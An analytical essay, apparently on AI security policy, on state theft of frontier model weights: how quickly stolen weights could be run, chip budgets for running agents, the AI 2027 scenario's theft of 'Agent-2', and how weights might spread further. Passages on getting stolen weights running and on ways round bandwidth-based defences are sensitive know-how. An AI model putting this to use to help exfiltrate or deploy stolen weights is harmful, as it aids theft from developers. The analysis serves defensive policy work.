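Model weights largely avoid the problem of tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill. According to Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, MacKenzie and Spinardi define the opposite, explicit knowledge, as information that people can store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means". A file of weights fits that definition. Its developer needed a lot of tacit knowledge to train the model, but the thief gets the result without having to learn it. Stealing weights is therefore more like capturing a working aircraft than stealing its plans, except that the thief can also run as many copies of the model as his chips allow.

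To use stolen weights, a thief also needs a program that applies them in the right order and the table that converts text into numbers, but he would probably steal both along with the weights. If he got only the weights, he could infer much of the model's structure from how the file is organised and guess the rest. He would know within minutes if a guess was wrong, because the model would produce nonsense, so he could try many in a day. An engineer with a stolen turbine design may have to wait months for a new part before finding out that it fails.

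The best evidence on how long it takes to get stolen weights running is the leak of Meta's first Llama model in March 2023. About a week later, a programmer released software that ran it on an ordinary laptop. Meta had already published code for running the model, and the smallest version had only 7 billion parameters. A closed frontier model would be harder, especially if its developer wrote its software for chips the thief doesn't own, as Google does for Gemini. Still, Chinese companies already run models with trillions of parameters. A leading Chinese laboratory could probably get a stolen model running within weeks, or within days if it also had the developer's software for running it.

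The thief would have to check that the model was genuine. Beria worried for years that the atomic secrets were a trap, whereas a laboratory could quickly expose a fake model by testing it on hard problems. These tests would be much less likely to reveal a hidden weakness that the owner had planted, so the thief might hesitate to use the model for sensitive work.

A stolen model loses its value much faster than a stolen aircraft design. A fighter may serve for 30 years, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A thief who needed a year to get a stolen model running might be able to download an equally good one by then. A three-year delay, which was tolerable for a bomber, would make most stolen weights worthless.

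### How many chips would it take?

Suppose a Chinese agency steals a model that has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and uses 50 billion of them for each token. The agency runs the model on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which each have 128 gigabytes of memory and can do roughly 800 trillion operations a second. The weights alone would nearly fill eight chips, so the agency uses groups of 16 to leave room for the text the model is working on.

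The number of tokens one chip can process each second is

T = (C × u) / (2 × A)

where C is the chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and A is the number of active parameters. The 2 is there because each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition. With u at a cautious 10 per cent, T is 800 tokens a second.

If we also assume that an AI agent working nonstop reads and writes a total of 80 tokens a second, mostly reading, then one chip supports ten agents and a group of 16 chips supports 160.

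A low estimate of China's supply of AI chips is enough for this comparison. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private analysts expected several times as many, and Chinese firms also own large numbers of Nvidia chips.

| Use of the stolen model | Chips needed | Share of 200,000 chips |
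|---|---|---|
| 160 agents | 16 | Less than 0.01% |
| 10,000 agents | About 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 10 million chat users, each using 10,000 tokens a day | About 4,300, if peak demand is three times the average | 2% |
| 100,000 agents | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 million agents | 100,000 | 50% |

An intelligence service could run a few thousand agents to look for software flaws on a small fraction of these chips. To run a million AI researchers, a state would have to take half of the chips away from other work, and the researchers would need more for their experiments.

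The result depends heavily on the number of active parameters, which the leading American developers don't publish. If the model had 500 billion active parameters instead of 50 billion, every figure for agents beyond the first row would be ten times higher, and a million agents would need five times as many chips as Kessler estimates Huawei made that year. Agents that have to remember very long documents would also need more memory, so each group of chips could run fewer of them.

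### Why insights are closer to blueprints

To use a stolen training technique, the thief has to fit it into his own software, find settings that suit his data and chips, and train a model. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies best to AI in this case. A document may list the settings that worked but not the reasons they worked, and the engineer who knows what to do when training goes wrong still works for the victim.

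Even so, an AI laboratory's secrets are probably easier to use than a jet engine's. Much of what its engineers know is in code, so a thief who takes the whole training program has something closer to a working production process than to a design for one. The thief would still need the right chips and data to run it. A thief can also test many techniques on small models first, which takes days, although some methods that work on small models fail on large ones.

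Even a country with no frontier laboratory could run stolen weights on rented chips, so absorptive capacity matters much more for insights than for weights. For a state with a strong AI industry, stealing the weights also makes stolen insights more useful, because the model could help its engineers understand the stolen code.

### The theft in AI 2027

Dean's supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, forecasts how a theft of weights might happen. In it, China steals the most advanced American model, Agent-2, early in 2027. The leading American company has by then reached roughly SL3 and is about six months ahead. The US government learns of the theft within a month and helps the company improve its security, but reaching SL5 takes about a year. When Dean polled people at security workshops, they largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

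Dean doesn't estimate how long China would take to start using the model after stealing it. He describes China narrowing the American lead by taking the weights, so he must be assuming that this delay is short compared with six months. That seems reasonable for running the model. Whether China could use the model to speed up its research is less certain, since it would have fewer chips for agents and experiments.

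The time needed to copy the weights matters too. Dean grades a company's defences by whether they can stop a theft that takes less than two months. If China already had access when the company finished Agent-2, spent two months copying the file and needed another two weeks to run it, it would have the model after two and a half months. Without the theft it would have waited six months, so it would gain three and a half. If AI progress sped up so much that models were outdated after three months, China would have only two weeks to use the stolen one before it was outdated.

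That is a reason to think one theft might matter less than the scenario suggests, but China might steal later models as well. In the scenario, the company prevents this partly by closing many of its fast internet connections, since the next model, Agent-3, takes up about 10 terabytes and would be slow to copy out over the rest. This defence works less well if thieves can compress the file, or if much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning that they can distil into a smaller model.

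The assumption that the US government would find out within a month also looks optimistic. Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's main uploads. If nobody noticed the loss of Agent-2, the company would have less reason to improve its defences before training Agent-3.

### Would the thief pass it on?

Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to several countries, but each buyer still had to build a plant. Copied weights are identical to the original, so a third country that obtained them from the thief would have exactly what the thief had. It might not need many chips to run them either. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the 16 chips in the example would cost about $280,000 a year. A small state or a criminal gang could afford that, provided it found a cloud company that didn't vet its customers.

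A state that has stolen a frontier model has good reasons to keep it secret. Sharing it would give away the advantage, might reveal the theft, and could help the state's enemies. Dean expects China to become more secretive after it takes Agent-2, watching its researchers more closely and further limiting what each of them can see. An ally might be allowed to use the model over a network, as ordinary customers do now, without receiving the file.

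The thief may not be able to keep the weights secret, however. Each new holder is another target for spies and possible source of leaks. In an invented example, if each holder had a 10 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 19 per cent with two holders and 41 per cent with five. A third country would try the least secure holder, so the developer's defences would no longer determine how safe the model was.

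The model's abilities could also spread without the file. A Chinese company with access to the stolen model could use it to train its own model. If the company then published the new model's weights, anyone could download some of the stolen model's abilities and might never learn where they came from.
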